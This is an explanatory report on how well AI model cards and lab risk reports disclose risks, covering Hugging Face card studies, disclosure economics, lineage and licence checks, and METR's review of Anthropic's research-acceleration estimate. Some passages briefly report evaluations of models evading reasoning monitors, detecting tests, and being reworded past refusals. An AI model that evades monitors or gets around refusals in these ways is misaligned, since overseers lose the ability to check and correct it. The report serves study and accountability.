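In the first of two studies with readers, 50 developers recruited online compared RiskRAG's reports with the risk text in the original cards of two language models. They also wrote an email asking a manager to approve a model for screening job applicants. Most of the developers (74%) preferred RiskRAG's report. On a five-point scale, they rated it higher than the original text for covering a wide range of risks (4.46 against 3.40) and for offering clear ways to reduce them (4.08 against 3.08). They did not rate it significantly easier to understand or more relevant to the task.

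In the second study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for describing photographs or transcribing speech. They first chose from short descriptions. They then read about a real incident, such as a system that labelled a Black couple as "gorillas", along with either RiskRAG's report or the risk text from the original cards, and chose again.

Developers named significantly more risks and more ways of reducing them after reading RiskRAG's report. But they changed their choice about as often with RiskRAG (82%) as with the original text (76%), a difference of two people out of 38. Everyone also read about an incident, which may have caused much of the rethinking. Rao and colleagues report that developers became less confident in their choice after reading about the risks in either report, with no statistically significant difference between the two.

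These studies show that developers can discuss more risks when they have a list in front of them. But the participants were choosing models rather than documenting their own, so the studies don't show that developers would publish those risks.

### Users rarely ask about risks

Users' questions give developers little reason to write about risk. In *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer studied 11,278 discussions containing user questions on Hugging Face model pages, dated from May 2022 to January 2024. Software sorted the posts by wording into 31 topics, including error messages, memory requirements, training data and requests for compressed versions.

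None of the topics was about bias or harm in general. The closest was a group of 63 posts about sexual content and censorship, compared with 310 about licences and 616 asking for versions in compressed formats such as GGUF. The software only recognised topics with at least 60 posts, and it left 3,790 posts unsorted, so it could have missed a small number of questions about risk.

Toma and colleagues also read a random sample by hand, which is better evidence. They found 419 questions and matched each one, where possible, to the section of Mitchell and colleagues' template that should answer it. The template had a place for 178 of them. None of the 419 belonged under ethical considerations or caveats, so such questions probably make up less than 1% of all questions. Ten belonged under out-of-scope uses, though most of those came from users who wanted to know how a model differed from others.

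The people who ask questions on a model's page are mostly trying to get the model working. Someone who rejects the model as too risky is unlikely to stay and discuss it, and a job applicant the model screens out will probably never see the page. The result shows that developers hear little demand for risk information, but it doesn't show how many people need it.

Owners don't always respond to what users ask for. About 29% of the discussions were still open with no reply, and an owner who leaves users' questions unanswered is unlikely to write a section that nobody has requested.

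### Fear of losing users or being blamed

Developers might also leave risks out because they worry that warnings could put people off, and competing for a place on a leaderboard could add to that worry. The most relevant evidence comes from an experiment by Liang and colleagues, who added cards to 42 popular models and compared their downloads with those of 92 similar models. They uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022, and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after.

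To separate the effect of the cards from general changes in downloads, they used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in models with new cards) − (change in comparison models)

If downloads rise by 10% for models with new cards and by 4% for the others, the estimated effect is 6 percentage points. The team first divided each model's downloads by its earlier average, so that a few very popular models would not dominate the result.

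Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, almost the same as the 2.4% rise in the comparison group, so the cards had no visible effect. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change.

The small number of models is a better explanation for the difference between the two batches than the Thanksgiving holiday, which Liang and colleagues suggest may have hidden an effect in the first. Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within the three weeks after both uploads, and the comparison models went through the same holiday. The results are some evidence that a detailed card can attract users, and they show no sign that it drives them away.

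These results are weaker evidence about the effect of warnings. The team added whole cards, so clearer instructions could have attracted users even if a paragraph on risk put some people off. A direct test, which nobody seems to have done, would give similar models cards that differ only in whether they include a risk section.

In its card for PeopleNet, a program that detects people in images, NVIDIA warns that the program may fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on people who are more than 20% hidden, and in dark lighting. Bhat and colleagues single out the card as unusually good. But knowing these weaknesses helps customers use the product, so publishing them doesn't show that NVIDIA would be as open about harm to people other than its customers.

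Fear of legal liability could lead developers either to omit a risk or to disclose it. A written warning might help prove that a developer knew about a danger, or it might help the developer argue that users had accepted the risk. The second motive seems to influence popular cards, since most of their limitations sections contain disclaimers. None of the studies of uploaders included a question about leaving out risks for legal reasons.

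### Developers who aren't worried

Many developers may have considered the risks and decided that none were worth mentioning. This would often be reasonable, for example with a small model that sorts film reviews or a student exercise that nobody else will use. But there is no direct evidence of how often this happens, because researchers have counted empty risk sections without asking the uploaders what they thought.

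Researchers could survey uploaders whose cards name no risk and ask what could go wrong with their model before showing them a list of examples. Those who named a serious problem unprompted would have known about it and left it out. Those who recognised a problem only from the list would resemble the developers in the RiskRAG sessions, and those who still saw no problem after considering the list would be unworried. People who had deliberately hidden a risk might not admit it, but the answers would still separate explanations that look identical from the cards alone.

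### When silence means bad news

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that silence reveals bad news when sellers know more about their products than buyers do. The argument assumes that sellers can stay silent but can't lie.

Suppose models have a risk level from 1 (safest) to 5 (most dangerous), each level is equally common, and every developer knows their own model's level. Developers want readers to think their model is safe. If readers assume that a silent developer's model has the average risk of 3, developers at levels 1 and 2 will publish their results, because their models are safer than readers assume.

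The models with silent developers are now at levels 3, 4 and 5, with an average of 4. Once readers realise this, a developer at level 3 also does better by publishing. That leaves levels 4 and 5, with an average of 4.5, so the developer at level 4 publishes too. Only developers at level 5, the most dangerous, stay silent, so readers can conclude that a silent developer's model is at that level. Economists call this unravelling.

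Hugging Face doesn't meet several of the argument's conditions, so many developers there publish no evidence about risk, and readers don't treat an empty card as a warning.

### Why silence shows so little on a hub

Readers usually can't check a developer's claims about risk. Anyone can write that a model is safe, and testing it for every harm that matters would take far more effort than reading the card. Developers of safe models therefore can't easily prove that their models are safe, so the first step of unravelling never happens. Publishing also takes work, because even an honest developer has to run tests and write up the results.

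Developers may also not know how risky their models are. Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, showed in 1985 that when investors can't tell whether a manager has any information, only some informed managers disclose what they know. A manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one who knows nothing.

The same five risk levels show how much difference this makes. Suppose that half of all developers have tested their models, that readers know this, and that the untested models have an average risk of 3. Developers who found a level of 1, 2 or 3 publish the result, while those who found 4 or 5 stay silent along with everyone who didn't test. For every 100 models, 50 are untested, 10 are at level 4 and 10 are at level 5. The average risk of the silent models is

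(50 × 3 + 10 × 4 + 10 × 5) / 70 = 3.4

This is only slightly worse than the overall average of 3. If just 10% of developers had tested their models, the average for the silent ones would be about 3.06, and silence would be almost meaningless. The hub is probably closer to this second case, because in 2024 only 15.9% of usable models had evaluation results of any kind, and many of those probably measured accuracy rather than harm.

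Unravelling also depends on readers being suspicious of silence. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In their laboratory game, one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or stay silent. A second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate.

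The first players tended to reveal high numbers and withhold low ones, as the theory predicts. But when a number was withheld, the second players guessed too high on average, so first players with low numbers gained by hiding them. Repeated feedback on the true numbers made the second players more sceptical. People who download models rarely get such feedback, because they seldom learn what a silent developer knew.

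Some readers treat thin risk sections as suspicious. One developer in the RiskRAG research felt that the original card was "actually hiding information about its risks". Another thought the documentation only pretended to convey "actual information". Both had seen RiskRAG's longer report, and the researchers had picked models whose cards had relatively detailed risk sections. People may notice what a card leaves out mainly when they have a fuller document to compare it with, which visitors to a hub usually lack.

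### How much should a missing warning change a reader's mind?

A calculation shows how much a reader can learn from a warning or its absence. Suppose a reader initially sees a 50% chance that a developer is worried about a model's risks. Suppose also that 3% of worried developers write a warning, and that 1% of unworried ones do too, perhaps by copying it from another card. These figures are invented, but they give an overall rate of 2%, the same as on the hub in 2024.

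Bayes' rule gives the probability that a developer is worried, given a warning:

(0.5 × 0.03) / (0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 75%

Without a warning, the calculation uses the 97% of worried developers and the 99% of unworried ones who write nothing:

(0.5 × 0.97) / (0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 49.5%

A warning is therefore fairly strong evidence that the developer is worried, while silence changes the reader's estimate by only half a percentage point. Silence is much more informative when warnings are common, as in the second column of this table, which uses warning rates 30 times as high.

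| | Warnings are rare | Warnings are common |
|---|---|---|
| Worried developers who write a warning | 3% | 90% |
| Unworried developers who write a warning | 1% | 30% |
| Chance of worry after a warning | 75% | 75% |
| Chance of worry after silence | 49.5% | 12.5% |

A developer who writes a warning is equally likely to be worried whether warnings are common or rare, because in both cases worried developers are three times as likely as unworried ones to write one. The chance that a silent developer is worried depends on the share of each group that writes nothing. When warnings are common, only 10% of worried developers are silent, compared with 70% of unworried ones, so a silent developer is probably unworried.

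Silence is mildly reassuring in this example but a bad sign in Grossman and Milgrom's argument. Which way it points depends on whether worried developers tend to warn people or hide what they know. If they hide it, and the first pair of rates is reversed, silence raises the chance that a developer is worried to 50.5%. Even if every warning comes from a worried developer, silence lowers that chance only to 49%. With a 50% starting point and an overall warning rate of 2%, silence can't move the estimate by more than about one percentage point in either direction, whatever developers' motives are.

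The calculation also depends on where warnings come from. If worried and unworried developers get the same text from software or a parent model's card at the same rate, neither the presence nor the absence of a warning is evidence of whether a developer is worried.

Readers can learn more from a missing warning when the developer normally writes one. Google's cards, for example, tend to contain a lot of safety language, so readers would have good reason to ask why if Google published one with no risk section, but not if a hobbyist who has never written a warning published an empty card.

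### Risks disclosed outside the card

Even an unusual gap in a card may not mean the developer stayed silent, because the information may be in a technical report or on another page. In *ES-Trace*, Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) measured how much this matters for 26 code-writing models from ten publishers. They looked for information on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, such as consent for data use, workers' pay and energy consumption.

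The team first examined only the model cards. They then followed the links in each card and its metadata to papers, dataset pages and code repositories, and checked which model each document described. For every document and aspect, a language model answered five yes-or-no questions about the evidence and quoted a passage to support each "yes". The average disclosure score was 1.77 out of 5 for the cards alone and 2.82 with the linked documents included.

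An empty field on a model card can be misleading, because the developer may have published the information elsewhere. Hugging Face's metadata has a field for carbon emissions, and all 26 cards left it out, although some of the technical papers gave figures. One automatic tool identified the paper for OLMo 2 7B, an open language model, but still listed the model's energy use as missing. The paper reports that the initial training used 131 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted about 52 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

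Looking only at the cards also gave a misleading picture of how disclosure changed over time. Using the cards alone, Xu and colleagues counted 14 large declines in disclosure between releases and 7 large improvements. When they included the linked documents, they counted 7 declines and 16 improvements. Someone who read only the cards would have thought that these developers were becoming more secretive, when they had mostly put more information in other documents.

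Most models had no evidence on working conditions, fair wages or legal employment anywhere in their documents, including the linked ones. Some links led to documents about a different model or version, so a reader could easily mistake a disclosure about another release for one about the model in question.

Ethical sourcing is a different subject from the risks of using a model, so the scores might not rise as much for misuse or bias. When Bhat and colleagues checked the papers linked from the cards they rated, they often couldn't find the missing information. They also argue that a link is a poor substitute for a warning in the card, since academic papers are written for researchers and many users won't read them. A developer who describes a risk only deep in a technical report has still disclosed it, but most people who download the model may never learn of it.

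The 26 models also come from publishers that tend to write technical papers. Rao and colleagues point out that many models on Hugging Face have no associated paper or code repository. When a hobbyist's fine-tune has an empty card, readers often have no other documentation to check.

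## Are the statements in model cards that can be checked true?

When researchers have checked which model a developer started from, the card has usually been right. Licence labels often leave out restrictions that came with the training data. Accuracy scores in cards tend to be higher than the scores other people get, but the largest comparison used different test data, so it doesn't show that developers exaggerated. No published study seems to have tested models against the safety statements in ordinary cards on a hub.

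Nobody can observe what a developer believes about risk, but errors in the statements that can be checked give some idea of how carefully and candidly the developer wrote the card.

### Reported scores for 500 sentiment models

In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) examined models that sort text into positive, negative and neutral. They found 1,207 of these on Hugging Face in August 2024 and kept the 500 with the most downloads. The top 100 accounted for over 99.99% of downloads, so most of the 500 were not popular. The list includes uploads named "testing" and "my_awesome_model".

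Four people read every card and rated each of 39 elements of Hugging Face's template as fully covered, partly covered or missing, for a total of about 78,000 ratings. The final rating for each element on a card was the one the majority gave.

| Element of the card | Cards with no information |
|---|---|
| Out-of-scope use | 99% |
| Bias, risks and limitations | 96% |
| Recommendations | 96% |
| Direct use | 85% |
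| Training procedure | 85% |
| Training data | 68% |

Only about 20 of the 500 cards, or 4%, had any information on bias and risk. This supports the estimate that about 2% of all cards named a risk in 2024. People read these 500 cards in full, so unusual headings can't explain the low share.

The team then ran the models on three public datasets of tweets, Amazon reviews and sentences from financial news. They compared the results with the F1 scores in the cards. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of texts given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of texts deserving a label that get it):

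F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Of the 500 models, about 60% had cards that gave no score, another 10% had cards that used a different measure, and 4% failed to run. That leaves roughly 130 models, and about 88% of them did worse in the new test than in their cards. According to the paper's abstract, about 88% of authors "overstate their models' performance", but that 88% is only about 115 of the 500 models.

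"Overstate" is also the wrong word. Hardly any cards named the data behind their scores, so Kadasi and colleagues couldn't repeat the developers' tests and used the three public datasets instead. A developer who truthfully reported 0.85 on hotel reviews would count as overstating if the model scored 0.70 on tweets. Almost any model does worse on unfamiliar text, so a figure like 88% could arise even if every developer had been honest.

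Many of the models weren't meant for English. The tweets and the financial news are in English, but about half of the first 50 models on the paper's list have names that indicate another language, such as Arabic, Russian or Indonesian. The paper cites a German model as a popular model that performs poorly, because it ranked 12th for downloads but 266th on the easier tweets. The language of the tweets is a much simpler explanation for its low rank than a misleading card.

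Unclear labels could also have lowered some scores. For 23% of the models, it was hard to tell which output meant positive and which negative, and a wrong guess would make a good model score very badly. But the new tests favoured developers in one way, because they included the training portions of the public datasets, and about 55 of the 500 models had trained on at least one of those datasets.

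Kadasi and colleagues also collected 1,000 Reddit comments, mostly from political discussions about ten Asian countries, and had four students label them. The models' average F1 on these comments was 0.41, compared with an average of 0.74 across the cards that reported one. Random guessing would score about 0.33 if the three labels were equally common. The students often disagreed, so some of the gap reflects unclear comments. Still, a user who relied on the cards would have expected far better results on text like this.

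For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 users of Hugging Face models. Nine said that a model's accuracy or speed often differed from the developers' claims. Two said they had sometimes failed to reproduce results after following the developers' steps with the same data, and even the same hardware. Using the same data is fairer than testing on new data, but these were recollections, and the researchers didn't repeat the tests. The interviewees also mentioned misnamed models, broken scripts and missing training settings, any of which could make results differ from the claims without dishonesty.

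Most developers don't report how accurate their models are, so there is no claim to check. According to Horwitz and colleagues, fewer than 15% of models on Hugging Face report accuracy.

### Checking the parent model from the weights

Horwitz and colleagues found that developers name a parent for fewer than 30% of models. Hugging Face doesn't verify the parents they name. This matters for risk because a fine-tuned model inherits weaknesses from its parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that prompts designed to attack a parent work better on its derivatives than prompts designed for unrelated models. A reader who knows the true parent can look up its known problems.

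Comparing two models' weights can help check a model card's claim that one was fine-tuned from the other, because fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that compares a small sample of weights from the same positions in two models. On one of its measures, 1 means the samples point in the same direction and values near 0 mean they are unrelated. A compressed copy of the language model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

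Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on models whose parents they could confirm from the developers' documentation. It picked the right parent for all 13 models in the main test and made no false match among 107 unrelated pairs. It can also check the proportions used in a merge. The developer of Monarch-7B had published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30% for the model's three parents, which few readers could have verified. The tool estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1% from the weights, so the developer's report was accurate.

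Similarity doesn't show which of two models came first. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, work this out with a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. They treat each model's weights as a point in space, and calculate

overlap(A; B, W) = cosine of the angle between (B − A) and (W − A)

where A and B are the two models and W is the witness. Suppose a parent has two fine-tuned children, and training moved them the same distance in perpendicular directions. Seen from the parent, the children are 90 degrees apart, so the overlap is 0. Seen from either child, the parent and the other child are only 45 degrees apart, so the overlap is 0.71. The model with the lower overlap is therefore probably the parent. The method can fail when both children changed in similar ways, or when the child changed much less than the witness.

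Li and colleagues tried this on 176 language models in 16 families, which they built from model-card metadata and descriptions on Hugging Face. With one witness, the inferred direction from parent to child matched the one given on Hugging Face in 95.3% of cases, and averaging over all available witnesses raised this to 99.4%. This suggests that uploaders rarely get parent and child the wrong way round.

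It is much weaker evidence of whether the two models are related at all. If someone falsely named a parent for an unrelated model of the same shape, that model would be far from the whole family. The parent and the witness would lie in almost the same direction from it, so the method would probably still label it as the child.

Li and colleagues separately checked whether models were related, using a test from *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) that compares models' outputs. It confirmed 146 of 160 declared relationships and wrongly linked one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. Li and colleagues assume that the test missed the other 14 relationships, but those declarations could be false. Even if all 14 were, about 91% of the declarations would be right. The team favoured models with many downloads, so declarations for less popular models may be less reliable.

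There have also been serious disputes about where models came from, and Bin Adil and Aamir recount three:

- In June 2024, outsiders showed that the makers of Llama3-V had copied much of it from another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.
- In September 2024, volunteers compared the weights of Reflection-70B, which its promoters had presented as a breakthrough fine-tune, and found that the claims didn't hold up.
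- In July 2025, an anonymous group reported that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE closely resembled Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The correlation on one measure was 0.927, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Alibaba's.

These cases became known because the models attracted attention, so they can't show how often uploaders give false origins. A match in the weights doesn't prove misconduct. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which presents a similar test, recommends combining its scores with release records and human review.

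Weight comparisons also can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. Chae and colleagues point out that developers rarely disclose such influences in a standard way, although a model can pick up another model's refusal habits through them. A card can therefore name the right parent but leave out another model that shaped the new model's behaviour.

### Licences and training data

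*An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2025) found that 65% of Hugging Face models had no recognisable licence tag to check, according to *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026).

When a model has a licence label, the label often doesn't match the terms of the training data. Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains from a dataset, through a model trained on it, to an application that uses the model. One widely used model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but of the 21 training datasets its developers declare, nine have no licence and three require derivatives to keep the same conditions.

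Where the licence was known at every stage from dataset to model to application, the model kept the dataset's type of licence in 65.4% of cases. Licences written for machine learning, which may ban uses such as surveillance, were kept in 55.8% of cases at that step and in only 4.2% at the next, from model to application. Laufer and colleagues found that developers of derivative models also tend to drop restrictions. A permissive label is therefore poor evidence that nobody upstream objected to a use.

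Jewitt and colleagues call this "license laundering", which makes it sound more clearly wrong than it is. Courts haven't settled how copyright applies to model weights, and a developer may sincerely think that a dataset's terms don't extend to a model trained on it. The chains also overlap heavily, with a tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounting for 89.5% of the cases in which a licensed model was trained on unlicensed data. The study covers only popular models with declared training data, and 7.1% of models on the hub declare any.

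Other licence problems involve missing paperwork. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 3.2% of models with a permissive label include both the full licence text and a notice naming the rights holder. Leaving these out can breach the licence, but it doesn't make the label false.

Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, is a clearer case. It circulated under the permissive MIT licence without the rights holders' agreement. Developers who trusted the licence label may have repeated the mistake in good faith.

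None of these studies tested whether developers used the datasets they name. That is much harder to check than a licence label, because an outsider can examine only the finished model.

### Do models behave as safely as their cards suggest?

The closest test of safety statements is *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026), which took 56 safety claims from the system cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Outsiders could test only 29 of them by putting questions to the model. Most of the others concerned the companies' internal processes or tests that outsiders could not repeat.

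A standard set of harmful requests covered 17 of the 29 claims, and refusal was the appropriate measure for nine of those. Both models refused more than 95% of the original requests. The team then tried 1,836 reworded versions on both models and found responses that contradicted six of the nine claims.

Software flagged 312 apparent failures, but people who read them confirmed only 19. A few failures disprove a claim that a model never does something, but not a claim that it usually refuses to do it.

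Some of the contradictions also depend on how one reads the claim. In a passage about a particular test of bias, Anthropic wrote that Claude's tendency to leave some questions unanswered "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". Moshood and colleagues counted a list of ethnic slurs as evidence against this. The list was a real failure, but Anthropic could fairly reply that the sentence was about that test.

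A similar study of a hub would face the same problems on a larger scale. Researchers would have to find cards that describe a model as safe or its training data as filtered, decide what each developer meant, and measure the model's behaviour. If they relied on software to judge the models' answers, they could wrongly accuse many developers, since people rejected 94% of the failures that software flagged here.

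Many risk statements are also too vague to be wrong. The stock warning that a model "may generate harmful content", which Chae and colleagues criticise, would be true even if the model produced something harmful only once in a million answers. By contrast, readers can check the gender-bias example in the albert-base-v2 card in minutes.

### Error, staleness, selective testing and deceit

An error elsewhere in a card has different implications for the risk section depending on its cause. No study has measured whether developers who report unreliable scores also write unreliable risk sections. The cards for the sentiment models couldn't settle this, because only about 20 of the 500 had any risk information.

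An honest error, such as a misnamed model or a mistyped score, suggests that the developer was careless and may have made mistakes about risk too, so the reader has reason to check the facts in the risk section. But careless mistakes should make a model look worse about as often as they make it look better, so they give the reader little reason to think the developer is hiding something. The same applies to errors made by a program that drafts cards.

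A statement in a model card can be true when the developer writes it and later become outdated. If the developer replaces the weights without updating the card, its safety results describe the old model. The file history shows whether the weights changed after the card did. Statements can also become harder to check over time. The official copy of the Amazon review dataset is no longer available, so anyone repeating an old test on it has to find another copy.

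With selective testing, every number can be accurate and the card still flatter the model. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, all of which are really 80% accurate, and tests each on 400 examples. Chance alone gives each result a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02

or 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of ten results will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high. The developer would report about 83%, and someone who tested that version on new examples would get about 80%. A developer who tests only in favourable conditions may see few failures and sincerely believe that the model has few risks. A short risk section would then reflect how little the developer had looked, with nothing deliberately concealed.

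Proving deceit requires evidence that the developer knew the statement was false, and none of the large studies has any. Researchers could at least narrow down the explanations by testing each model on the developer's own test data, on new examples from the same source and on a different kind of text. A large gap between the reported and measured results on the developer's own data would point to an error, a changed model or deceit. If the gap appeared only on new examples from the same source, selective testing would be more likely. If it appeared only on a different kind of text, the model would be less reliable outside its original setting. Kadasi and colleagues mostly did the last of these tests, which is the least informative about honesty.

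If a developer invented a score, readers should give no weight to the developer's statement that the model is safe. A specific warning would still deserve some attention, because admitting a weakness rarely makes a model more attractive. The exception is a warning that also advertises the model, such as a claim that it is dangerously good at hacking.

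## Do the leading labs' own reports match what outsiders find?

In the best-documented case, an outside evaluator agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its models was low, but thought the company had understated how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic also worded the public version of its report more firmly than the private version. Such comparisons are rare because outsiders seldom see a company's internal documents.

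### System cards and risk reports

The largest companies publish far more about risk than most people who upload models to a hub do. In its November 2026 documents on GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, OpenAI reports how the model behaved in simulated workplace tasks, whether it mentioned obstacles that blocked its work, whether it showed signs of detecting that it was being tested, and how well it evaded monitors that read its reasoning.

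Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover its models over several months, including some it hasn't released. The first two came out in February and August 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February sets out its argument about sabotage in numbered claims. The August report is 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August document, describes one of the document's tests, CoBench. The test measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. An unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Outsiders can't repeat the test, but they can see what result would change the company's assessment.

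The public versions of these reports leave some text out. In an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, and commercially sensitive text whose value to the public didn't justify publishing it. The company's technical staff and some outside reviewers could read the full version, and Anthropic asked the outside reviewers to comment on the redactions.

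Companies differ greatly in how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored IBM at 95 out of 100, and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, though the researchers had changed some of the questions and the companies they covered. The index measures whether a company discloses something, so a misleading answer could still earn credit.

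### The threshold for faster research

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

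Anthropic treats the threshold as an early warning. The company worries most about a self-reinforcing process in which AI improves AI, equivalent to scaling up by a factor of 1,000 to 10 billion within a year. A company could therefore pass the threshold and still reasonably think the immediate risk was low.

Passing it would still have consequences, because Anthropic planned to have several safeguards in place by then, including ambitious security projects and complete logs of its critical AI development work. Mowshowitz thought the company was not close to finishing all of them. Anthropic therefore had a reason to prefer the answer "not yet", although there is no evidence that this influenced what it wrote.

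In the public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

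METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version and calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but left out the company's doubt. Readers could take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and they had no way of knowing that Anthropic thought it might already have passed the threshold. The missing sentence contains no technical detail, so it is hard to see how a competitor could have used it.

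Anthropic's risk report covered the period to 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low, but considered it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Anthropic had privately said much the same.

### How METR estimated the speed-up

METR's review was part of a larger investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. These staff held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models, mostly for analysing the data.

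METR also received test scores for unreleased models, which matter because a company can use a model in its research without selling it. Brinsa notes that METR did not ask for or receive access to try these models itself. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for information, although it gave METR more access than METR had expected.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores rose in two periods:

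speed-up = (points gained per month since October 2025) / (points gained per month before October 2025)

A result of 2 would mean that Anthropic's models now gain in six months what used to take a year.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 |
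| Overall judgment of most of METR's team | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also unsurprising |

The confidence interval reflects uncertainty about each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later increase look larger than it was. The public numbers therefore don't prove that progress had doubled. METR based its overall judgment partly on evidence it couldn't publish. That judgment was about October, so it can't show by itself that Anthropic was wrong about July.

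The threshold also depends on the cause of the speed-up. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If progress was twice as fast and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

times as fast. On a strict reading, that would fall short of the threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. On Cotra's reading of the policy, in which the doubling only has to be plausibly due to AI, Anthropic had already crossed it.

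Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. In informal Slack polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Even if that estimate was right, they still had to wait for training runs, and many of the extra experiments may have led nowhere. A company's belief about acceleration therefore depends partly on which staff and measurements it chooses to rely on.

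### What Anthropic redacted

METR said in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly where the gaps are.

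Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

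Anthropic's reason is plausible. If a training method has doubled the speed of progress, publishing it could make AI research more dangerous and end Anthropic's lead. But Anthropic could give the same reason for withholding embarrassing evidence, and outsiders couldn't tell which it was withholding. They have to trust METR, which is more credible because it has been willing to criticise Anthropic in public.

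METR had less freedom in a smaller review of the August report's section on misalignment, or AI systems acting in ways their developers would object to. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that the company could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions during the company's review. But readers can't tell from a published review how often a company would use its veto, because they might never learn of the reviews it blocked.

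### Ratings and the evidence behind them

In its February report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

Much of the problem was a survey that asked Anthropic's staff what the model could do. METR criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". This may have been a simple mistake, but only someone who had seen the underlying responses could have found it. METR was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated research in an important field.

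METR also said in this review, published in May, that the argument overlooked a large speed-up before AI could do all the research by itself. METR and Anthropic had differed on this issue over the August report.

If the August report erred on misalignment, it overstated the risk. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. But the company also wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", and that it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz, however, found the arguments weaker than expected and leaned towards "medium".

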